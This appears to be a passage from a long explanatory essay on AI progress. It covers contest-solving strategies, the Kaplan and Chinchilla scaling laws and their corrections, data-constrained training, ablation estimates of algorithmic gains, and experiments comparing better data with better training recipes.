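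Hand-made strategies were still raising contest scores in 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes one called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, the system submits ten that differ from one another, and the model uses their scores to write better ones. On the IOI 2025 problems, GenCorrect raised a small specialised model's score from 291 to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.

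Much of that gain comes from having more attempts, because 291 is the score for a single attempt. Taking the best result on each subtask from 200 independent attempts gave 461. GenCorrect scored slightly higher with only 50 submissions, so its main benefit was using a limited number of submissions well.

A larger system tailored to the contest then scored 535 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems, in an unofficial run under the contestants' time limits. The best human scored 498. But contest training alone was less effective. With a single attempt at the 2025 problems, the larger specialised model earned 51% of the points, while GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model from another developer, earned 66%.

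Even simple written advice can help a fixed model. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) tested models that write kernels, small programs for graphics chips, and revise them after errors. Adding advice aimed at each type of failure, with everything else unchanged, raised OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B's share of correct kernels from 21% to 33%.

### Why structure can outlast strategy

A strategy like o1-ioi's makes up for a weakness in a particular model. When OpenAI allowed o1-ioi 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any strategy, so it could write many of the right programs but couldn't reliably pick them out. A hand-made ranking formula helps much less once a later model can check its own work. The rotational symmetry of physics, by contrast, remains just as true however capable the model is.

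Some parts of a strategy are also more general than others. The o1-ioi engineers split every problem into subtasks in advance. GenCorrect instead shows the model all the subtasks and lets it choose, which takes far fewer attempts. The rest of GenCorrect's strategy is mostly a search guided by feedback, which is a general method in Sutton's sense.

Building accurate knowledge into a network isn't always worthwhile, because it can increase the compute the network needs. The equivariant transformer in Brehmer and colleagues' test used about 61 FLOP per parameter per token in training, compared with the usual 6. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, explains that built-in structure has to reduce the loss by more than the same compute would if it were used to train a less compute-intensive network on more data. It therefore compares designs only after choosing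 the best model size, amount of data and settings for each. Many published comparisons use a fixed dataset instead, which favours built-in structure because the less compute-intensive network can't use its spare compute to learn from more examples.

Evidence at large scale is scarce. Brehmer and colleagues stopped at 1e19 FLOP, about a millionth of what the largest language models of 2024 used, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained only models that fit on a single chip. Both studied problems whose symmetries are known exactly, and language has few such symmetries. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general models, found no controlled measurements of how the value of built-in structure changes with scale in models that work through language. Researchers can't yet predict which structure will suit a given dataset, and *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific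 Inductive Biases* (2026) describes the choice as largely trial and error.

There is even less evidence that strategies lose their value. A proper test would apply the same strategy to several generations of a model and check whether the benefit shrinks. Ficek and colleagues tested GenCorrect on two models of different sizes, and the larger one benefited more, gaining 158 points between the first and fifth rounds compared with 108 for the smaller one.

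## Scaling experiments: varying model size, data and compute

A scaling experiment changes only the scale of one system, unlike a head-to-head test, which compares different systems. Researchers keep the training recipe (the network design, source of text and training procedure) fixed, train many models with different numbers of parameters and training tokens, and fit a curve to the losses. The curve shows how loss changes with scale under that recipe, and developers use it to plan models that are too expensive to train more than once.

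### The first scaling laws for language models

The best-known early experiments come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The team, based mainly at OpenAI and including Dario Amodei, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whether the model was tiny or large, provided it had enough data. The loss followed similar laws for data and compute. The trends showed no sign of levelling off, although the team knew they would have to before the loss reached zero.

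These results fit the bitter lesson well, because scale mattered far more than design choices like the network's shape. With the number of parameters fixed, the team could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and hardly affect the loss. But the benefits of scale depended on data as well as compute, and returns diminished when the team enlarged only the model or only the dataset.

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how developers should divide their compute between model size and training data. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.73, where C is training compute, so a developer with ten times as much compute should use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same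 number of tokens, while MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly fewer tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, a DeepMind team repeated the exercise with larger models and reached a different answer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In their most direct method, they chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. At every budget, loss fell as model size increased, then rose again. Models below the best size were too small to make full use of the text, and models above it were so large that the budget ran out after too few tokens.

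The bottom of the valley marks the best model size for a given compute budget. As budgets grew, the best model size and the best number of training tokens both rose roughly with the square root of compute, so a developer with ten times more compute should raise each about 3.2-fold. The best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to all their results:

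L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from their runs. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the formula becomes

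L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.3478 + 2085 / D^0.3658

Suppose a developer starts with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The formula gives these predictions:

| Change | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2e20 FLOP | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Size × 10 | 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.2e21 FLOP | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2.33 |
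| Data × 10 | 1 billion | 200 billion | 1.2e21 FLOP | 0.36 | 0.15 | 2.33 |
| Both × 3.2 | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 1.2e21 FLOP | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.29 |
| Both × 10 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2e22 FLOP | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 |

With ten times more compute, splitting it evenly between model size and data gives a lower loss than using it all on either one. The advantage is modest here, but it grows as the imbalance between size and data gets worse. Even an infinitely large model trained on only 20 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.17, which is higher than that of the 10-billion-parameter model in the last row.

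When model size and data both increase tenfold, the loss falls by 0.40, and each accounts for half of the drop. The developer used the extra compute to train the larger model on more data, so compute does not contribute a separate reduction.

The credit that model size and data each get here doesn't depend on which is increased first, because the formula assumes that their effects add. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the benefit of a larger model depends on how much data it is trained on. *Skaling* (2026) combines this feature with exponents like Chinchilla's, and its formula mostly predicts the loss of models outside the fitted range more accurately than Hoffmann and colleagues' does.

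### Model size as a driver of progress

For the compute that DeepMind had used on Gopher, the new results recommended a model about a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model and called it Chinchilla. They compared the two on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and on BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks:

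| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute per token in use | 560 billion FLOP | 140 billion FLOP |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also beat MT-NLG on three of the four common-sense benchmarks for which both had results, although MT-NLG had more than seven times as many parameters and, by the 6 × N × D rule, used almost 50% more training compute.

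The comparison with Gopher is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, and a different mixture of the same data sources. Hoffmann and colleagues could afford only this one comparison at full scale. Still, the result agrees with their prediction from 400 smaller models, and a bigger model could be better in itself only if those other differences had very large effects. Making a model bigger helps when it is a good use of compute, but between 2020 and 2022 developers often built models that were too big for the compute they had.

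### Why Kaplan's advice was wrong

Exponents of 0.73 and 0.5 imply increasingly different model sizes as compute grows. If compute grows 1,000-fold, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model about 155 times larger, versus about 32 times larger for an exponent of 0.5.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the error by first reproducing it. They trained models of up to 901 million parameters with a set-up close to Kaplan and colleagues' and corrected its faults one after another, in more than 900 runs altogether. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best model size changed as follows:

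| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' original | 0.84 |
| Also counts the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shortens the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matches the decline in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tunes batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 |

A model's last layer turns its internal results into a probability for every possible token. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted computation, which understated the total by about 10% for a large model and about 90% for a very small one. This made small models look smaller than they were, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did.

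The warm-up is an opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises gradually. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up every model for about 1.6 billion tokens. A small model needed many extra tokens to get past this phase, so at low budgets the experiments favoured small models trained for longer. They also used the same batch size of about half a million tokens for every model, which left small models with only a few hundred updates.

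Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, namely that Kaplan's team had not matched the later decline in learning rate to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that this made little difference, and they got an exponent of 0.50 without any decline in the learning rate.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the gap between the two laws to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula, then analysed them using Kaplan's counting method and range of model sizes. They got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting explained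 only about 40% of the gap, but they started by reproducing a figure of 0.88, which lacked the batch size adjustment already included in the published 0.73.

The effects of all these faults fade as models grow. They still led to bad advice about large models, because researchers can afford to run many experiments only on small models and have to extrapolate from the results.

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake, though a less damaging one. Two of their methods implied about 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants they published for the third method's formula implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. They also noticed that margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's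 team confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The paper had also rounded an exponent too coarsely. The corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, as the other two methods do, so the replication strengthened Chinchilla's main conclusion.

### Why developers now go past the optimum

Many developers now train on far more text than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, sometimes using about 2,000. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinchilla's ratio is best only for minimising loss with a fixed training budget. A company with many users also has to pay for inference, and a smaller model costs less to run.

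The model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.13. By the same formula, a model with 5 billion parameters would reach that loss after about 500 billion tokens. Training it would take 25% more compute, or an additional 3e21 FLOP, but each token it processed for users would take 10 billion fewer FLOP. The smaller model would therefore use less compute overall after processing about 300 billion tokens for users, which a popular service could reach quickly. There is a limit to how far the model can be shrunk. A model with a billion parameters could not reach a loss of 2.13 with any amount of text, because its size alone keeps its loss above 2.17.

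Predicting the results of such long training requires experiments with many different ratios of tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to models trained with the same number of tokens per parameter, then used them to predict the losses of models with other ratios. On average, Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in those losses, and Kaplan's explained only 50%.

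Model size has also become ambiguous. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses which to use for each token. All the parameters take up memory, but only those in use count towards compute. For a model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion at a time, 20 tokens per parameter could mean 200 billion tokens or 2 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula doesn't determine which, because they fitted it to models that use all their parameters for every token.

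Adding experts seems to help. Hoffmann and colleagues describe it as a way to get a large effective size with relatively little computation. They cite a 2022 study that found the benefit shrinks as models grow, but warn that the study may have underestimated the benefit because it used a fixed number of training tokens. Knowing that a model has a trillion parameters therefore tells us little about how much compute it used or how capable it is.

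### Experiments with limited data

Chinchilla's recommendation assumes that developers can always find more text. If they can't, they can train on the same text several times. Each pass through a dataset is called an epoch.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this with about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. The first few repeats were almost as useful as new text. Their largest model made four passes through 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that had seen 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised their results in a formula for effective data, meaning the amount of new text that would have been equally useful:

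D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. For small R the formula gives nearly full value to each repeat, but the value then decays:

| Passes through the data | Equivalent amount of new data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 14.9 × U |
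| Unlimited | 16 × U |

Large amounts of compute can thus replace some of the missing data. With only 100 million unique tokens, the team more than halved the loss by using larger models and many more passes over the data, which took about 7,000 times more compute than the best single-pass model. Adding computer code to the training text also made up for missing data, and could help as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

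Repeating the data too many times can do harm, because the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The formula misses this, implying only that further repeats eventually become useless. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With the standard recipe, too many passes over the data raised the loss, and so did too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with this recipe was 3.75.

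They then increased weight decay, which constantly pulls all parameters towards zero to discourage memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Larger models now did steadily better, and the fitted curve pointed to a limit of 3.43. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Combining both changes gave an estimated limit of 3.17. By their estimate, the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match that.

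These limits describe infinitely large ensembles that nobody can train. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it performed as well as if they had used 3.75 times as much data. Running several models for every user would be expensive, but distillation removed most of that cost. A single model with 300 million parameters that learned from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement.

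Researchers have since tried to turn these findings into practical rules. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi et al., 2026) added an overfitting penalty to Chinchilla's formula and found that strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman et al., 2026) showed that, even with this recipe, adding compute eventually stops helping. With 100 million tokens, the loss bottomed out at 3.35 at about 1e19 FLOP and was predicted to rise with more compute. Adjusting weight decay and the learning rate to each model's scale and adding ensembling lowered the loss to 3.27 at that budget and to below 3.20 with ten times more compute.

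Other techniques give smaller gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained models to predict text after hiding random parts of the input, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. Bryant's *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends smaller datasets and more passes over them as data becomes more expensive.

Sutton wrote that learning seems to scale arbitrarily with computation. When text was limited, the standard recipe for training language models did not scale this way, and it came close only after researchers improved the algorithm. The improvements fit his wider argument because they are general methods that contain no knowledge of language. But the evidence for them comes from tiny experiments. Chinchilla was trained on 7,000 times as many tokens as Kim and colleagues' main models. Their tests with up to 1.6 billion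 tokens suggest that the savings persist as datasets grow, but applying this result to the datasets that leading developers use requires a very long extrapolation.

### From loss to capability

A scaling law predicts only loss, but loss and capability usually improve together. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by loss alone and ran benchmarks only at the end of the project. The models with lower loss also made fewer mistakes on three sets of simple science and common-sense questions, and the best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9% on average.

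A given drop in loss improves some benchmark scores much more than others, though. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap of about 1%. Yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, almost 11 points higher on BIG-bench, and the same on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Some of the gain may come from other differences between the two models. But loss is also an average over every token, including many easy ones, so a small change in the average can hide a large change on the few tokens that determine whether an answer is right.

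Small experiments can't easily measure capability directly. Porian and colleagues note that most of the abilities people test without further training don't appear at all in models as small as theirs, and that predicting these abilities from small models remains an open problem. Post-training complicates this further, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics without making it better at predicting web pages.

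Loss also shows diminishing returns. Under the corrected formula, with compute divided optimally between model size and data, the part of the loss above the floor E shrinks in proportion to C^−0.178. Ten times as much compute removes about a third of this excess loss, and halving it takes about 49 times as much. Starting from the billion-parameter model in the example, successive tenfold increases in compute would lower the loss by 0.24, 0.16 and 0.11. If compute keeps growing about 5-fold a year, the excess loss halves roughly every two and a half years, but each halving requires far more additional compute than the one before.

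We can't easily tell how much room for improvement is left, because nobody can observe the floor on loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate it at 1.69 and Besiroglu and colleagues at 1.82. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 is 0.28 above the first estimate and 0.15 above the second. Diminishing returns in loss also don't necessarily mean diminishing returns in usefulness, since the last few hundredths of improvement in loss may include much of the difference between a plausible proof and a correct one.

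### What a fixed recipe leaves out

Scaling experiments measure how much adding compute improves performance when the software stays the same, which makes them the best foundation for estimating software progress by subtracting compute's contribution from the total. But each result holds only for its own training recipe. When Kim and colleagues used stronger weight decay, the gap between the loss and its limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of parameters. This is much faster than Chinchilla's N^−0.34, although Kim and colleagues' small dataset makes the two results hard to compare directly. Porian and colleagues found that tuning small models better changed the best way to divide compute between model size and data.

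Chinchilla outperformed Gopher mostly because its training used the same amount of compute more efficiently. In the production function, this gain counts as an algorithmic improvement, even though it came from research on scaling.

For the same reason, a smooth curve of loss against compute doesn't show that compute alone would have produced today's models. The models on the curve are transformers trained with a well-tuned procedure, and people had to invent both. To find out how far developers would have got with the methods of 2012 and the chips of 2026, researchers have to train models with the older methods.

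## Ablation experiments: what better algorithms and better data were worth

Anson Ho and others used a statistical model to estimate that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out which algorithms could have saved so much, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with older methods and measured how much extra compute these needed to match modern ones.

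### Replacing one part at a time

They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped in older components one by one. After each swap, they tried several learning rates and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. With 20 tokens per parameter, each run takes about 1.6e15 FLOP, or four seconds on a chip that sustains 4e14 operations a second.

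| Modern component | What it replaced | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each block of layers | Rescaling them after each block | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter | Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one step size for all of them | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding, which tells the model how far apart two tokens are | Sinusoidal encoding, which gives each token's place in the text | 1.44-fold |
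| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU, a simpler function | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | Older schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

None of these changes saved as much as half the compute, and together they saved less than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, keeping the optimiser the same. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but they measured only a 1.33-fold difference. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older network design for text, and measured a 7.9-fold advantage, compared with the 21.7-fold advantage predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

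They suspect that the components of each generation of models work best together, so an old component may do worse in a modern model than in the one it was designed for. For example, Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, greatly reduces the compute needed to train transformers, but the best LSTMs mostly used other optimisers. Ablations that remove one component at a time therefore tend to exaggerate how much each contributed, and multiplying results from different papers exaggerates the total even more.

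The combined figures, which come from curves fitted to many runs, are rough. Comparing individual runs gives a gain of 2.7 rather than 1.33 over the older transformer, and 5.9 rather than 7.9 over the LSTM.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test everything that changed over the period, so they took rough estimates of some gains from other papers: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these, the total gain at small scale is only about 76x, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000x.

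Some changes might save more compute in larger models, so they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family. After subtracting an assumed floor of 1.9, the lowest loss for a compute budget C followed these formulas:

- modern transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093
- older transformer: 74.9 / C^0.089
- LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

Ten times more compute removes about 19% of the modern transformer's excess loss, but only 14% of the LSTM's. When the transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to match the improvement, so the transformer's compute advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. They estimate that the advantage was already 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models.

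The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the components that researchers added after 2017 seem to save about the same fraction of compute at every scale, at least over this range. The same seems true of the choice of optimiser.

Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's also became more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the Chinchilla formula instead of measuring it, and assumed that developers had followed each recommendation in turn. They used the formula's original constants and got a gain of 3.7. The corrected constants give about 2.4.

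They then extended all the curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3e22 FLOP | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

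The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, which is why Gundlach and colleagues attribute so much of the apparent progress in algorithms to growing compute. Developers with little compute would have gained far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 1e16 FLOP, algorithms improved efficiency only about 20-fold over the decade, compared with 32-fold from Moore's Law.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed a similar division. They call scale-dependent advances compute-dependent, and the rest compute-independent. To test this, they added techniques to a GPT-2-style model at two sizes:

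| Technique added | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two techniques simplify attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. They made the smaller model worse but did almost no harm to the larger one, as the theory predicts for compute-dependent advances. But layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-independent, lost much of their benefit when the model only doubled in size. If the benefit kept shrinking as models grew, these techniques would matter little in a large model.

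I would not rest much on this test either way, one might say, and the numbers themselves give a reason.

In the larger model, both forms of simplified attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition their gains should be above 1, not below it. The runs also lasted only 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of full training for the larger model.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that controls on chips can't stop progress, because some techniques work with any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress considerably. Both views can be right if the techniques that work at any scale yield only small gains, as the ablations suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calls scale-dependence moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress would fail if compute remained unlimited.

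### How much the extrapolation can bear

The LSTM runs stopped at roughly 1e17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the curve to about 100,000 times as much compute. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho described a similar extrapolation in the paper's first version as heroic and pointed out that scale-dependence might change with scale.

To test how much a small error would matter, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponents without holding that loss fixed, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930, twice the current figure.

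The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain in all these variations, so that finding is safer than the total of 3,360. Both depend on the LSTM's curve keeping its shape far beyond the experiments. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, which probably hides some of the transformer's advantage on long texts.

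### The same models, improving at 63% a year or not at all

The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year and only adds compute. Its algorithm appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, over which its advantage stays at 2-fold.

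Both numbers are correct, but a forecaster who treats the 63% as a rate of invention and adds it to the growth in compute would predict more progress than the developer's current methods can produce.

### Better data with a fixed recipe

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same source of text, so their experiments couldn't measure the value of better data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead fixed the training recipe and changed the text, in 416 experiments with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest experiment used about 1.1e22 FLOP, far more than any of the ablations.

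Li and colleagues started with 240 trillion tokens from web pages. The best filter they found was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. They trained it to recognise text like the answers in a set of instructions, or like popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. On a set of 22 language tasks, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, a 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 34.2 after training on C4, an older public dataset. It scored 36.9 with RefinedWeb and 38.7 with FineWeb-Edu, two newer public datasets, and 44.1 with their filtered dataset.

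Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result. When Li and colleagues removed training text that overlapped with MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, the model's MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

A model trained on the new data beat Meta's Llama 2 7B by five points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute. This comparison overstates the value of the data alone, because the two models' recipes also differed and Meta had used far more text than Chinchilla's ratio recommends. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer who divided compute well between model size and training text could have matched the benefit of Meta's extra tokens with about four times more compute instead of seven.

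The ranking of datasets hardly changed with scale. Scores from models with 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those from models with 412 million, and 0.98 with those from models with 2.8 billion. Developers can therefore choose data by testing it on smaller models, at least within this range. The correlations don't show whether the best dataset's lead, measured in compute, grows or shrinks with scale.

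People were poor judges of which documents would help a model. Adding reputable sources, such as Wikipedia and books, even lowered the score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data from 31.1 to 29.9. This resembles Sutton's bitter lesson, since a learned method that needs little compute beat human judgement, though people still chose the examples that the classifier learned from.

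### Old and new recipes on old and new data

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment that varied both the training recipe and the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public dataset, then trained models on the combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web.

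They used five compute budgets, from 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP, and looked for the best model size for each combination. Loss would have been a poor way to compare models trained on different texts, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They then calculated how much less compute the newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score:

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain at 1e19 FLOP | Gain per year |
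|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both together | about 15-fold, from the yearly rate | 1.57-fold |

Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent when measured in benchmark points. At 3.16e18 FLOP, a simple model that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. When measured in compute, independent gains of 12.0x and 3.7x would multiply to 44x, which is about three times the joint gain. Multiplying separate gains also overstated the total in the ablations on single components.

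The results also depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. The Pile, a dataset from around 2020, did much worse than OpenWebText although it is larger and more varied. It includes code, patents and legal opinions, which are little help with multiple-choice questions in plain English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it made large training runs possible by keeping calculations stable and fitting models into memory, but it saves no compute in a small run that would have succeeded anyway. Some changes, such as those that reduce the compute needed for long texts or inference, barely show up in their test. They also tuned little besides the learning rate, so the figure for recipes is less certain than its margin of error suggests.

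Data quality may matter less in larger models. A small model has little capacity and uses some of it on bad text, while a large one may have enough capacity for almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a developer training on trillions of tokens would have to repeat many times. Nobody has tested whether these effects are large enough to reverse the result. The experiment also left out text written by models or paid experts, which leading developers now use heavily.

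### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this argument before the experiment was run. He compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says that their designs are practically identical but Qwen3 performs far better, almost entirely because it was trained on more data that is closer to the tasks people test. He also points to what AI companies pay for expert-written questions, answers and practice environments. He compares this to the era of expert systems, when experts supplied rules instead of examples.

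Millidge says he is arguing from experience and offers no detailed evidence. Qwen3 also used more compute than Llama 2, so the comparison doesn't isolate data quality. But he proposed testing his claim by training an old and a new recipe on old and new data with the same compute, and bet that the data would matter more. Patel and Han ran a very similar experiment, and at their scale the data did matter more.

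In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives weight to both better data and scale-dependence. He notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily, because a scale-dependent algorithm's advantage grows only with more compute.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks that people use "algorithmic progress" for five quite different things:

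- improvements to the learning algorithm itself, which he guesses were worth less than 10-fold between 2018 and early 2026, apart from the transformer
- techniques that let models handle long texts, whose value he can't estimate
- engineering for particular chips, which has a ceiling because no chip can be more than fully busy
- better data, including distillation from stronger models
- changes such as reinforcement learning that give models new abilities, and that he doesn't think a saving in compute can describe

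As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on Li and colleagues' set of language tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and data for 8. He chose these numbers to fit the total, and says he has no experience training language models. Still, his guesses for algorithms and data are not far from the 3.7 and 12.0 that Patel and Han measured several months later.

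A commenter objected that Byrnes relied too much on Gundlach and colleagues, who had tested only a handful of techniques. The commenter listed many newer ones, and one of Gundlach's co-authors replied that the paper covers only 2012 to 2023 and that several of the newer techniques are important.

In another comment, a co-author disagrees with readers who take the paper as support for Millidge. These readers reason that if most algorithms were worth so little, data must have supplied the rest. The paper doesn't attribute the remaining 6.5-fold gap between its total and the estimate of 22,000 to data, and it doesn't address what drove capabilities more broadly. It measures gains as savings in the compute needed to reach a given loss, and better data can raise benchmark scores a lot without reducing loss on a fixed text by much.

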